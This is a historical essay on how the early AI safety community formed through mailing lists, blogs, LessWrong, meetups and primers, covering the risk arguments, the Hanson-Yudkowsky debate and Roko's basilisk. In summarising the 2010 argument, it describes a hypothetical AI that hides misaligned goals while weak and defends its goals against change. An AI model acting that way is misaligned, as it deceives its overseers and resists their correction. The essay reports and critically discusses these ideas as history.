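# How the Early AI Safety Community Was Built: Online Forums, Local Meetups and Introductory Texts

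## What the early AI risk community was trying to do

The early AI safety community was a loose group of a few hundred people who, between about 2000 and 2015, organised around the idea that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Most of them worked outside universities. They talked on mailing lists and web forums, held regular local meetups, and wrote primers for people new to the idea. The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that opened in 2000, was the main organisation dedicated to the problem for much of this period. The problem is now called alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

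The Singularity Institute's aim changed early on. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders meant to build the AI themselves. The wording changed in 2007, and in the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) the mission was to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", without specifying who would create it. A group with that second aim has to persuade other people, and much of the community's work was persuasion.

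### Existential risk

The community's central term, "existential risk", came from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Yale. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined it as a risk whose worst case would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom did not count a world war fought with conventional weapons because, terrible as it would be, humanity could eventually recover.

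AI was one entry on Bostrom's long list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. He ranked them roughly by probability but warned that the order was only a basis for discussion. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone switches it off. In the AI scenario, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

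Bostrom argued that these risks differ from others because nobody can manage them by trial and error. Societies learned to handle epidemics and reactor accidents by living through them and adjusting afterwards. Extinction would leave no one to adjust, so people have to take precautions beforehand, with no past disaster to point to. Anyone who accepted this had a reason to start working on AI risk long before dangerous AI existed.

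### The core argument, as it stood around 2010

The Singularity Institute set out its case in a short 2010 paper by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, with Shulman and other colleagues. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argued roughly as follows.

Machines may come to match human intelligence. An AI able to do most intellectual work that humans can do is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The paper gave no date for AGI. It acknowledged that nobody knew how to build it, and that researchers had underestimated the difficulty since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, an early landmark of the field. But it said it would be unwise to rule out AGI within decades, because better algorithms, larger research budgets, faster hardware and enormous datasets gave researchers advantages their predecessors had lacked. *The Intelligence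 Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) was similarly cautious, saying that broadly human-level AI "may be created" this century.

Such machines may then improve themselves. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine that does it as well as people do could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that each improvement would make the machine better at finding the next, but that the easiest improvements would be used up first. They admitted that the resulting speed was hard to estimate, but thought fast progress was more likely. By the time anyone had the right software, they argued, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. They also saw no reason to think that humans are near the limit of possible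 intelligence, since we are merely the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation.

A machine of this kind would not share human goals by default. The paper dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction and warned instead about machines that were indifferent to humans. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and raw material, and humans need both to stay alive. A machine with the wrong goals might also behave well while it was weak, because its makers would otherwise destroy it.

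Someone has to design an AI's goals in advance. The paper predicted that a capable machine would protect whatever goals it started with, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. This tendency would be very helpful if the initial goals were right, but disastrous if they were wrong. Getting them right is hard because human values are complicated in ways that people cannot see by introspection. The paper suggested that an AI might have to learn these values by observing people and asking questions, rather than start from a fixed list.

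Friendly AI was the early name for AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans. Yudkowsky and colleagues defined it by its "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". By January 2013, Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* had a looser definition, an AGI with a positive rather than a negative effect on humanity. The 2010 paper held that nobody can guarantee the outcome of an agent's dealings with the world, but that it may be possible to guarantee what the agent is trying to do. For example, an engineer inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue could not tell whether it would beat Kasparov, but might be able to tell that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

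The argument depends most on its steps about self-improvement and goals, and these were also the steps people disputed. The economist Robin Hanson debated self-improvement with Yudkowsky in late 2008 and expected a slower, more gradual process. If Hanson was right, people would have more chances to notice and correct failures, and less need to solve everything beforehand. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), an academic history of the field, questions the assumption that a very intelligent machine would consistently maximise some goal. Humans are the most general intelligence we know of, and they do not obviously behave like that. The 2010 paper also treated AI as mainly a software problem that needed new insight, whereas Burden and colleagues credit part of the progress after 2012 to a massive increase in computing power.

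Yudkowsky and colleagues thought the stakes were large enough, and the timing uncertain enough, to justify some preparation right away. They did not claim certainty, and their case for preparing did not depend on it.

### The main bodies and a chronology

Two organizations and an online forum appear throughout this history. The Singularity Institute worked on Friendly AI and, increasingly, on recruiting people and raising money for it. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, gave the subject a base at a university, though it also studied other large questions about humanity's future. LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI, opened in 2009, and most of the local groups grew out of it. Its regulars became known as the rationality community. They wanted to improve their own thinking, and only some of them worried about AI.

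Most of the dates below come from *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute (July) |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length technical proposal |
| 2002 | Bostrom defines existential risk |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford |
| 2006 | Hanson starts the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky goes on to publish the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning |
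| 2008 | The book *Global Catastrophic Risks* appears with a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI; Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the intelligence explosion |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky opens LessWrong (February) |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found the AI company DeepMind; Legg had earlier won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian namesake |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turns from outreach towards mathematical research |
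| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind (January); the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, opens; Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute gathers researchers in Puerto Rico (January) and distributes grants from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk; OpenAI announces itself (December) |

### Why organising came before research

The idea of organising was much older than the community. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute from 2011, traced it in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a post under his forum name (lukeprog, 2012). He recounts that Good proposed in 1970 that people start an association to consider the implications of very intelligent machines, and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. Nothing of the kind appeared for at least two decades.

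When the Singularity Institute opened, it had no discipline to join. Bostrom remarked in 2002 that little systematic work existed on existential risks of any sort. He suggested this was partly because the technologies were new, the subject was speculative and fell between disciplines, and people dislike thinking about depressing things. His own paper began outside the journals, as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on the institute's website, he described the paper as a "beefed-up version" of the talk.

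Machine ethics, a related academic field, is the study of how to build machines that behave morally. It had a symposium in 2005 and a book from Oxford University Press in 2008. But most of that work concerned machines far less capable than the ones Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind, and machine ethicists had little contact with the AI risk community.

The neglect is hard to quantify. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared Google Scholar results for work since 2018. There were 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction", or 940 with "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" added. In a sample of the results, all the beetle papers were about beetles, but many of the papers from the broadest risk search were unrelated to the subject. These counts are a crude measure, since they leave out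 government work and cover every route to extinction, not only AI. But they date from several years after the community's early period, and the literature was probably no bigger in 2005.

The first research task in the institute's 2011 plan was to "clarify the open problems", and the second was to visit universities, mathematics olympiads and programming contests to find people who might solve them. If annual fundraising grew by $500,000, the institute hoped to hire two more full-time researchers, among other things. There were hardly any jobs or grants in the subject in those years, but somebody who found the argument convincing could give money, argue online or tell their friends.

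Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the institute was "too small to carry out all the needed research", and argued for preferring work "whose benefits will compound over time". Recruiting fits that description well, as a new researcher may later bring in others. But a group that is gathering people for a problem it cannot yet do much about has few ways of finding out that it is wrong. This weakness came up in a discussion on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010), where one contributor argued that projects with visible results in the short or medium term are more accountable and get more reality checks.

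### The collective action problem

Another obstacle would remain even if everyone accepted the argument. Bostrom pointed out that reducing existential risk is a global public good, because everyone benefits if humanity survives, including those who did nothing to help. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, since each person can wait for others to provide them.

The incentives are worse for a subject that has no field around it. To use an invented number, research on AI risk might become workable once a hundred people do it, because there would then be colleagues to check proofs, senior people to supervise students, and donors who recognise the topic. The hundred-and-first person would be taking an ordinary job, but the first has to give up a normal career to write papers that nobody reads, and achieves close to nothing if no one follows. Even someone who cares only about humanity's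 survival has little to gain from starting alone.

Let *c* be what a person gives up by joining and *b(n)* the benefit of joining when *n* others already have. If *b(0)* is less than *c* but *b(100)* is greater, two situations are stable. Either nobody joins, because nobody has a reason to go first, or the field exists and keeps attracting people. People might be stuck in the first situation even if they would all prefer the second.

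In August 2010, the philosopher Nick Beckstead used a related point to defend existential risk work in the GiveWell discussion. Critics complained that each donor's chance of making a difference was tiny, and that tiny chances of enormous payoffs are a bad guide to action. Beckstead shared some of that worry but replied that each donor's chance is small largely because reducing existential risk is a collective action problem. I take him to mean that a small share in a large joint effort is different from a long shot. Each donor is like a voter, who has almost no power alone over an election that the voters decide together.

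Someone still has to take part before others do. It helps if a few people care little about what they give up, as the institute's founders seem to have done, and if taking part requires little. Opening a forum account or spending an evening at a meetup took a newcomer almost no effort, so a community could grow at a time when a research field could not. People also differ in how many others they want to see taking part before they join, a number sociologists call a threshold.

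### What evidence survives

The record consists mostly of forum posts and their comments, the institute's plans and papers, surveys of LessWrong readers, and later memoirs. Participants wrote nearly all of it, often with aims beyond recording events. The institute's 2011 plan, for instance, was partly a fundraising document. In it, the institute called itself "currently the only organization dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence", which is defensible because the Future of Humanity Institute had a wider remit. The institute also claimed that its research and outreach had "set the agenda" for the subject, but readers could not check this from the plan.

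Few participants wrote history for its own sake. When lukeprog posted the 2012 timeline of early ideas, the forum member Wei Dai doubted that it was worth the time. The reply was that history shows how many people contributed to the ideas, which reduces "unwarranted hero worship".

Parts of the record are missing or muddled. The Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991, carried much of the earliest discussion, and lukeprog reported that everything before 1998 was private by agreement among subscribers. Wei Dai then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive, and lukeprog replied, "I probably got the year wrong." Burden and colleagues date the institute's change of name to 2012, while other sources give 2013. They also found it unclear when the institute stopped trying to build advanced AI and turned to safety. Its tax forms offer some evidence, since the official mission changed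 in 2007, but the institute may have changed its mind well before or after that.

The largest gap in the surviving documents concerns people who heard the argument but did not join. They had little reason to write posts, fill in surveys or publish memoirs, so there is far more evidence about why people joined than about why others did not.

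## The first mailing lists and blogs, before 2009

In the 1990s, many of the people who later worried about AI were on the Extropians' email list, and most of them were then looking forward to AI. The Extropians were libertarian techno-optimists and transhumanists, meaning they wanted technology to lift the usual limits on human life and ability. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson among the prominent members, along with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

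In April 1999, Yudkowsky announced a more practical breakaway from the Extropians list, for people trying to bring about the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence arrives and transforms the world (*LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky 1999). He said people repeatedly complained that the Extropians list had too little talk of what to do now, that nobody on it had the resources to do anything, and that too many of the posts were poor. He would therefore approve each new subscriber himself. He hoped to attract internet tycoons, science fiction authors and AI researchers, and he was willing to let in any millionaire with a passing interest because the existing pool seemed "oversupplied with brains relative to money".

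The members aimed to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The charter excluded discussion of "whether a future is desirable in principle" and referred philosophy and ethics back to the Extropians. This left little room to ask whether the project was safe.

SL4, the breakaway list that lasted, was running by March 2000. That month a subscriber posted a newspaper report in which Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned that new technologies might cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Greg A (2000), the chief executive of a software company, replied in *Re: washington post article* that he had a solution, which involved his company's software.

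### Shock levels

SL4 stood for "shock level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised. Level zero was for people comfortable with the technology they already had, and level four was for people who could discuss the Singularity calmly. A Foresight Institute notice, *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". They had probably chosen correctly if the lower levels seemed boring and the higher ones flaky.

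Yudkowsky thought that most people could not think coherently about technology several levels beyond what they knew, and that if they joined a discussion of superintelligence, it would keep returning to whether superintelligence was possible at all. SL4 was for people who had got past that question. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, which announced the list's first online chat, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with moderators and a preference for advanced topics over "rehashing the basics".

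The problem with the shock level scale is that someone can be calm about superintelligence after thinking hard about it, or after reading a lot of science fiction. Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem in October 2000, writing in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale was supposed to measure what no longer shocked people, but that nearly everyone used it for what fascinated them. Being comfortable with an idea is also different from believing it. A former Singularitarian who commented on the LessWrong post *Shock levels are point estimates* was happy to discuss any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen.

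### Would AGI be safe by default?

The most important question on these lists was whether an AGI would turn out benevolent without anyone designing it to be. In an Extropians thread from September 2000, Michael Lorrey suggested that a superintelligence would quickly grasp that it owed its existence to its creators. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, replied that evolution had shaped the creators but not the machine, so nobody could assume the machine would share their evolved behaviour. Lorrey also expected programmers to copy much of the human mind, because they hate to start from scratch when working code exists. Yudkowsky agreed that he borrowed a lot from the human mind, but said he did not do so blindly.

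Others in the thread worried that an AI would be indifferent to people. A member called Zero Powers, quoted in Osborn (2000), *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, did not fear a malignant AI but could not see why it would "give a hoot about our puny, little problems". Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, asked Yudkowsky to stop using the word "Friendly" because it meant different things to different people. Leitl also pointed out that greater skill at manipulating reality serves bad ends as well as good ones.

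Yudkowsky had once believed that a superintelligence would inevitably be benevolent. By December 2004 he was calling this a mistake, and he explained how he had made it in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2004). His parents and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it led him to a wrong conclusion about machines.

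Gordon Worley was one of the members who followed him. Worley had come to SL4 from the Extropians and soon took Friendliness seriously as a problem. In December 2000 he asked, in *Hive mind Friendliness* (Worley, 2000), whether a hive mind, made of many individuals sharing one consciousness, could stay Friendly if its members disagreed. Part of his evidence was a novel by Ken MacLeod in which a hive mind on Jupiter pauses for a few seconds to argue with itself. Yudkowsky kept giving reasons to think that AGI was dangerous by default, and these eventually convinced Worley, though some other members were never convinced. When Worley recalled this two decades later, he did not single out the argument that had changed his mind.

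Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, accepted the danger but rejected the institute's answer to it. He had proposed building AIs that valued human happiness, which they would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) preserves an exchange from May 2003 in which Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine just as well. The design would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard answered that the essence of intelligence is a model of the world that predicts long-term effects. Foresight alone seems unlikely to help, though, because a machine that values smiling faces could foresee the mannequins and want them.

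Hibbard's political arguments were stronger. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), he argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and choose their values, whatever individual researchers wanted. He expected these AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than on researchers' desktops, a prediction much closer to what happened than the idea that a small non-profit would build the first AGI. He wanted a public movement and a government regulator. The institute had predicted that any rules Congress produced would be "completely unworkable", and Hibbard thought its side of the debate showed contempt for the public.

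Members also disagreed about how fast an AI would grow. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (October 2000), Yudkowsky reported that the AI developer Ben Goertzel expected a Friendly AI to grow slowly within a human economy, and he hoped to change Goertzel's mind. Goertzel then praised Yudkowsky's book-length proposal, *Creating Friendly AI*, as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. But in a much later essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he wrote that he had at least skimmed everything by Yudkowsky on the subject and still had not found a clear logical argument that AGI was so dangerous by default.

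The 2004 exchange was also about speed. Justin Corwin, who was trying to interest investors in a commercial AI project, expected AI to advance through a series of plateaus, with time to sell products along the way. Yudkowsky replied that Corwin had left out self-improvement. Once an AI could improve itself, it might go "FOOM", his word for a very sudden rise in ability, and there would be no decade of profits.

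He also accused cautious people of counting the same doubt several times. Suppose a coin has an 80% chance of being loaded to land heads nine times in ten. The chance that it is loaded and then gives three heads in a row is 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 58%. Someone who applies the 80% again at every flip gets (0.8 × 0.9)³, or about 37%, which is wrong because the coin is either loaded for all three flips or for none. Likewise, someone who accepts that powerful AI is likely should plan for its consequences without discounting each later step for the same doubt. This argument is correct, but it could only persuade people who already accepted that powerful AI was likely, and most people outside the list did not.

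### Chat channels and a lull

SL4 held its first chat in February 2002, on a server lent by the Extropy Institute. Chat let members who lived far apart talk in real time, but it took up a great deal of their time and could be hard to follow. In a May 2004 message, *Re: A conversation on Friendliness*, Metaqualia (2004) took a chat log about whether anyone could prove an AI safe and translated its technical lines into plain ones, such as "Very hard problem, wondering if there is a solution after all". Metaqualia also asked why people had to label such things "beyond human comprehension".

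Yudkowsky eventually stopped visiting the channel, which faded, and the community went through a lull. The mailing list lasted longer, and in June 2006 its members were arguing over his draft chapter on AI and existential risk, in which he criticised Hibbard's happiness proposal. Hibbard objected, and Yudkowsky (2006) explained in *Re: Two draft papers* that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but Hibbard had published his.

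### Why the lists produced few researchers

After several years, very few subscribers were doing research on Friendly AI. In its *2013 in Review*, MIRI attributed this to the audience drawn by Yudkowsky's early direct appeals, which had selected for "interest in future technology" rather than for people "able to reason well". Replies to his basic arguments resembled "the output of a free association task". He then wrote the Sequences to attract people who wanted to reason better.

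Some of the evidence supports this. A scale meant to measure composure had come to measure fascination, and Worley had drawn on a novel to think about hive minds. Worley himself came to a similar view, that many members believed AGI was dangerous but did not think well enough to help. At one point, Worley's trouble with basic probability frustrated Yudkowsky so much that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

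But MIRI had a stake in that judgment, because it was explaining why it would keep paying Yudkowsky to write for people interested in reasoning. The lists had also reached some very capable people, including Bostrom and Hanson, who came out of the Extropians, and Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, who argued with Yudkowsky by email about the limits of a theoretical AI design.

MIRI's results from 2013 suggest a different explanation. That year its staff spoke about controlling superintelligence to roughly 40 people at Stanford, 30 at Oxford and 20 at Facebook, among others, and had no specific evidence that these talks had won anyone over. A talk to about 50 people at a gathering of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, brought in donations. The Stanford audience could presumably reason well enough to follow the argument. MIRI attributed the difference to inferential distance,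 the number of unfamiliar steps between what listeners already accept and the conclusion. It had not expected results so soon, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that background matters as well as ability. The early lists did little to supply that background. Under the 1999 charter, introducing people to the subject was not the list's job, and SL4 preferred not to go over the basics.

Money was short too. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009), Yudkowsky described an early fundraising appeal he sent to several mailing lists. Members immediately began posting their reasons for not giving. Other people did give, and some sent him encouraging notes, but none of them said so on the lists, so a reader would have thought everyone was against it. He concluded in *The Craft and the Community* (2009) that this crowd of programmers, libertarians and science fiction fans was "stunningly bad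 at coordinating group projects". But money cannot have been the only constraint. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said in a conversation recorded by GiveWell (2011) that he thought the institute had enough funding for its work at the time, and that the obvious use for more would be to scale up the search for answers.

Even subscribers who were persuaded and able had nothing definite to work on. As late as 2011, the institute was still planning to clarify the open problems. Yudkowsky's standards also made small contributions difficult. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to a random AGI project at the last minute, because its builders would need to have worked with that level of concern for safety from the start.

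The closest thing to a test came in 2009, when the institute recruited from the new LessWrong forum. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, reported that 15 of the forum's readers had spent the summer in a big house in Santa Clara working on projects to reduce existential risk. The call for more fellows was also sent to SL4. LessWrong's readers responded within months, as the filtering account would predict, but the institute also offered them a house, company and a list of projects, which the mailing lists had not. The filter probably explains much of why the discussions went in circles, but the lack of jobs and defined problems seems to better explain why people like Worley, once convinced, did not become researchers.

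### The debate on Overcoming Bias

Mailing lists were also a poor format for some arguments. Yudkowsky's 2004 reply to Corwin quotes Corwin's essay a few lines at a time and answers each piece, so neither argument appears in full. In the same message, he wrote that comparing two plans was "probably the most complex issue that we can hope to discuss" on a mailing list. On Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a writer could develop an argument over many posts, each relying on the last, and anyone could read them, including people with no interest in shock levels.

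In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints 55 posts from the exchange, three of them by guests.

Hanson began with tools in general rather than AI. People use tools to improve other tools, he wrote, and occasionally a set of tools improves together very quickly. These bursts usually run out, and no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that plans to improve its tools in secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

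Hanson's real-world comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Despite this head start on one of the most powerful inventions of the century, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. New techniques also leak, so competitors catch up. He saw no reason to expect a small team of AIs to do better than UberTool.

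Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison. He focused on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and he believed this explained why human brains had taken over the world while Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped his team without changing their brains, whereas an AI could work on the system that does its thinking. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should gain more from past successes than human teams with good tools do, and much of their disagreement was about this question.

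Near the end, Yudkowsky set out his position in *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He expected a rapid rise, but thought his argument would hold even if it took two years rather than a week. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and about 10¹⁷ in two years. He expected that, by default, the builders would have only a shallow understanding of their AI. It would change itself haphazardly, and its values might drift until it could improve itself reliably, at which point it would permanently fix whatever values it then had. A Friendly AI would need builders with deep insight from the beginning.

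The comments were also useful. When Hanson listed the factors that let one competitor dominate the rest, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was using "unfriendly" to mean dominant, even though a very powerful mind could still be kind. Hanson reworded the sentence and added many of Yudkowsky's suggested factors to the list.

Hanson and Yudkowsky did not convince each other, and they debated the question again in person in 2011. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, wrote on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had won and that he saw no reason to find Yudkowsky's scenarios plausible. Caplan was writing well before the recent advances in AI, and said he would be grateful just to have self-driving cars within ten years. He also wished that Yudkowsky had given a probability and a date to make his prediction clear.

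## LessWrong as a meeting place from 2009

Readers of Overcoming Bias could comment on posts by Hanson, Yudkowsky and a few others, but most never wrote a post themselves. LessWrong opened in early 2009 with Yudkowsky's old posts as its first content, and any member could write new ones. Trike Apps, a software consultancy in Melbourne, built and maintained the site using Reddit's code, which let members vote every post and comment up or down.

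### How the forum worked

LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ*, which describes the site as it stood around 2014, explains how it calculated karma, each member's public score. Karma was the sum of the votes on a member's comments and shorter posts, plus ten times the votes on their posts in Main, the area for long essays. An essay that ended with a score of minus 5 therefore lost its author 50 points. This was a serious penalty, since the median karma that readers reported in *2011 Survey Results* was 40.

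Members needed 20 karma points to post in Main and a few points to post anything longer than a comment, so newcomers had to start by writing comments that other people liked. On the 1999 Singularitarians list, Yudkowsky had approved each subscriber himself, which would have been hard to do for a thousand people. On LessWrong, everyone who voted helped screen newcomers. Karma also showed strangers roughly whose judgment other members respected.

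Voting helped with another problem from the mailing lists, where supporters of a fundraising appeal had kept quiet while critics posted their objections. On LessWrong, supporters could show their support by clicking a button. Members were supposed to vote for comments that made their picture of the world more accurate, even if they disagreed with them, but they could also vote on whether they wanted a proposal carried out. It is unclear how closely people followed this etiquette, and some members thought LessWrong's users were bad at voting.

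Members posted small questions and half-formed ideas in the open thread, a catch-all page they renewed regularly. The instructions on *Open Thread, September 2010* (2010) were to "celebrate" an unwieldy discussion by turning it into a full post. Around that time the site's organisers proposed a separate Discussion area for such material. They also worried that the high standards, jargon and karma penalties were intimidating newcomers. Once the Discussion area existed, authors could try out a post there and move it to Main if readers liked it. Editors promoted the best Main posts to the front page, which gave busy readers a short list.

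The wiki held definitions of the site's jargon and an index to the Sequences. On SL4, members had complained about repeatedly going over the basics. On LessWrong, they could vote a repeated mistake down and link to the essay that dealt with it. This saved a lot of time, but anyone who disagreed with the majority had to read a great deal first. According to the LessWrong Wiki, people needed to read up before arguing that a god exists, that some morality would compel any mind, or that there is an easy way to make superintelligent AI safe. The same page conceded that the members' agreement might come from groupthink, or from people copying earlier opinions.

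The meetup tools probably did the most to turn readers into local groups. Any member could announce a meetup through a link beside their username, and readers could sign up for emails about new ones nearby. Without such tools, readers would seldom have met. The 2012 reader survey had about one respondent for every 484,000 Americans, which works out to around ten in a metropolitan area of five million people. Many readers skipped the survey, so the true number was higher, but still too low for them to meet often by chance.

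### The ban on discussing AI

Yudkowsky kept AI off the site at first. Members could not discuss the Singularity or AGI until the end of April 2009, according to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*. The title was one of members' joke names for the banned subjects, and they called the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

Yudkowsky (2009) explained the ban in *And say no more of it*, shortly before the site opened. He admitted that he had written too much about the Singularity on Overcoming Bias in the previous months, because the material had been building up in his head for years. He wrote that a forum meant for a general audience might shrink and disappear if this continued.

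Yudkowsky also thought that Friendly AI was bad for volunteers' motivation. Someone who hands out flyers about rationality can see the point of them. But if the flyers are meant to raise money to pay theorists, whose theory would eventually let somebody build a safe AI, they seem dull compared with the AI. Outsiders could do little to help with the research. In principle, a flyer that helps two causes is worth more than a flyer that helps one, but Yudkowsky had found that people were not correspondingly more enthusiastic about it.

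Yudkowsky was open about wanting recruits. He had spent years trying to start a Singularity movement directly, but "it just wasn't getting traction", so he now planned to produce people who reasoned well and then "try to recruit some of them". He insisted that this would fail unless the site took rationality seriously for its own sake, and that he had to accept that many members would never join his cause. One reader objected that nobody can fully serve an open purpose while also working towards another. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that for imperfect people, aiming straight at a goal is sometimes a poor way to reach it.

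The ban seems to have mostly worked, though AI still came up. When one member posted a list of unorthodox opinions, largely about AI, another told him the thread should stop because the subject was banned until May. Members also discussed creating a sister site for AI, or labels that would let uninterested readers hide posts about it.

AI was supposed to become one cause among several on the forum after April, but that did not really happen. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, a member pointed out that many people on LessWrong had other interests, but the Singularity Institute was the only organised cause there, even though Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that others were welcome. Another member wanted the site to separate from the institute altogether. The institute had a large advantage over any rival cause because its co-founder had written most of what the members had in common.

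### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a member called Roko posted an argument about a future superintelligent AI built to do good. Such an AI could have helped more people if it had existed sooner, so it might punish anyone who had known this and had not done all they could to create it. Punishment could not change the past, but people who foresaw it might work harder to create the AI. By this argument, only people who had heard the idea were in danger, so reading the post was harmful. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the monster that kills people who look at it.

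The argument is weak. Once the AI exists, punishing people uses resources and gains it nothing, so the threat only works if people in the past believed that the AI would follow through anyway. They can also refuse to give in to such threats, which removes the reason to make them. And many possible AIs might make conflicting demands, with no obvious reason to obey one rather than another.

Yudkowsky deleted the post, rebuked Roko harshly, and banned the subject for about five years. He later said that he had not thought the argument was correct, but was angry that someone who believed he had found a harmful idea would publish it, and worried that somebody might find a version that worked. The post reportedly distressed a few readers.

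The ban failed as moderation. Members normally voted down bad arguments and explained the mistake in public, but they could not explain why this one was wrong. Some argued that a warning would have protected vulnerable readers without censoring everyone else. The ban also made the idea famous. Copies circulated elsewhere, outsiders assumed that LessWrong's members believed the argument, and journalists were writing about it years later. Around 2014, the site's FAQ directed anyone curious about deleted comments to an uncensored thread on Reddit.

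The damage to the community is harder to judge. Asked to describe LessWrong briefly in the 2012 survey, one respondent wrote "EY cult", after Yudkowsky's initials, and another wrote "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter". Both were reading the site and may have been joking. The number of survey responses grew more than sixfold between 2009 and 2011, so the episode did not stop people from arriving, but people who heard about the basilisk and stayed away would not appear in those numbers.

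### Who read the site

Scott Alexander, one of the site's most popular writers, started its regular survey of readers, according to *The LessWrong Community Census*. The 2011 survey got 1,090 responses in 33 days, and the 2012 survey got 1,195 in 23 days. Neither was a random sample, because Alexander posted the questionnaire on the site and anyone who saw it could answer. Many people he knew with close ties to the community had not heard about the 2012 survey until he mentioned it. By another member's count, 1,390 accounts had written at least ten comments by then, but only about 600 respondents had ever commented, so the remaining account holders had either left or not taken part.

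The respondents were mostly young men who worked with computers or were still studying. In 2011, 89% were male and 8% were female. The median age was 25, 43% were students, and about a third were in computing, but only 43 people worked in AI. The 2012 figures were nearly the same, with 10% women, a median age of 26, and 39 people in AI. A little over half lived in the United States.

In 2011, 28% of survey respondents had been around since Overcoming Bias, 24% had come from other blogs, and 11% had come through a friend. Another 18% had arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry, and this rose to 22% the next year. The blog named most often in 2011, by 18 people, was Common Sense Atheism, which Muehlhauser had written before he ran the Singularity Institute.

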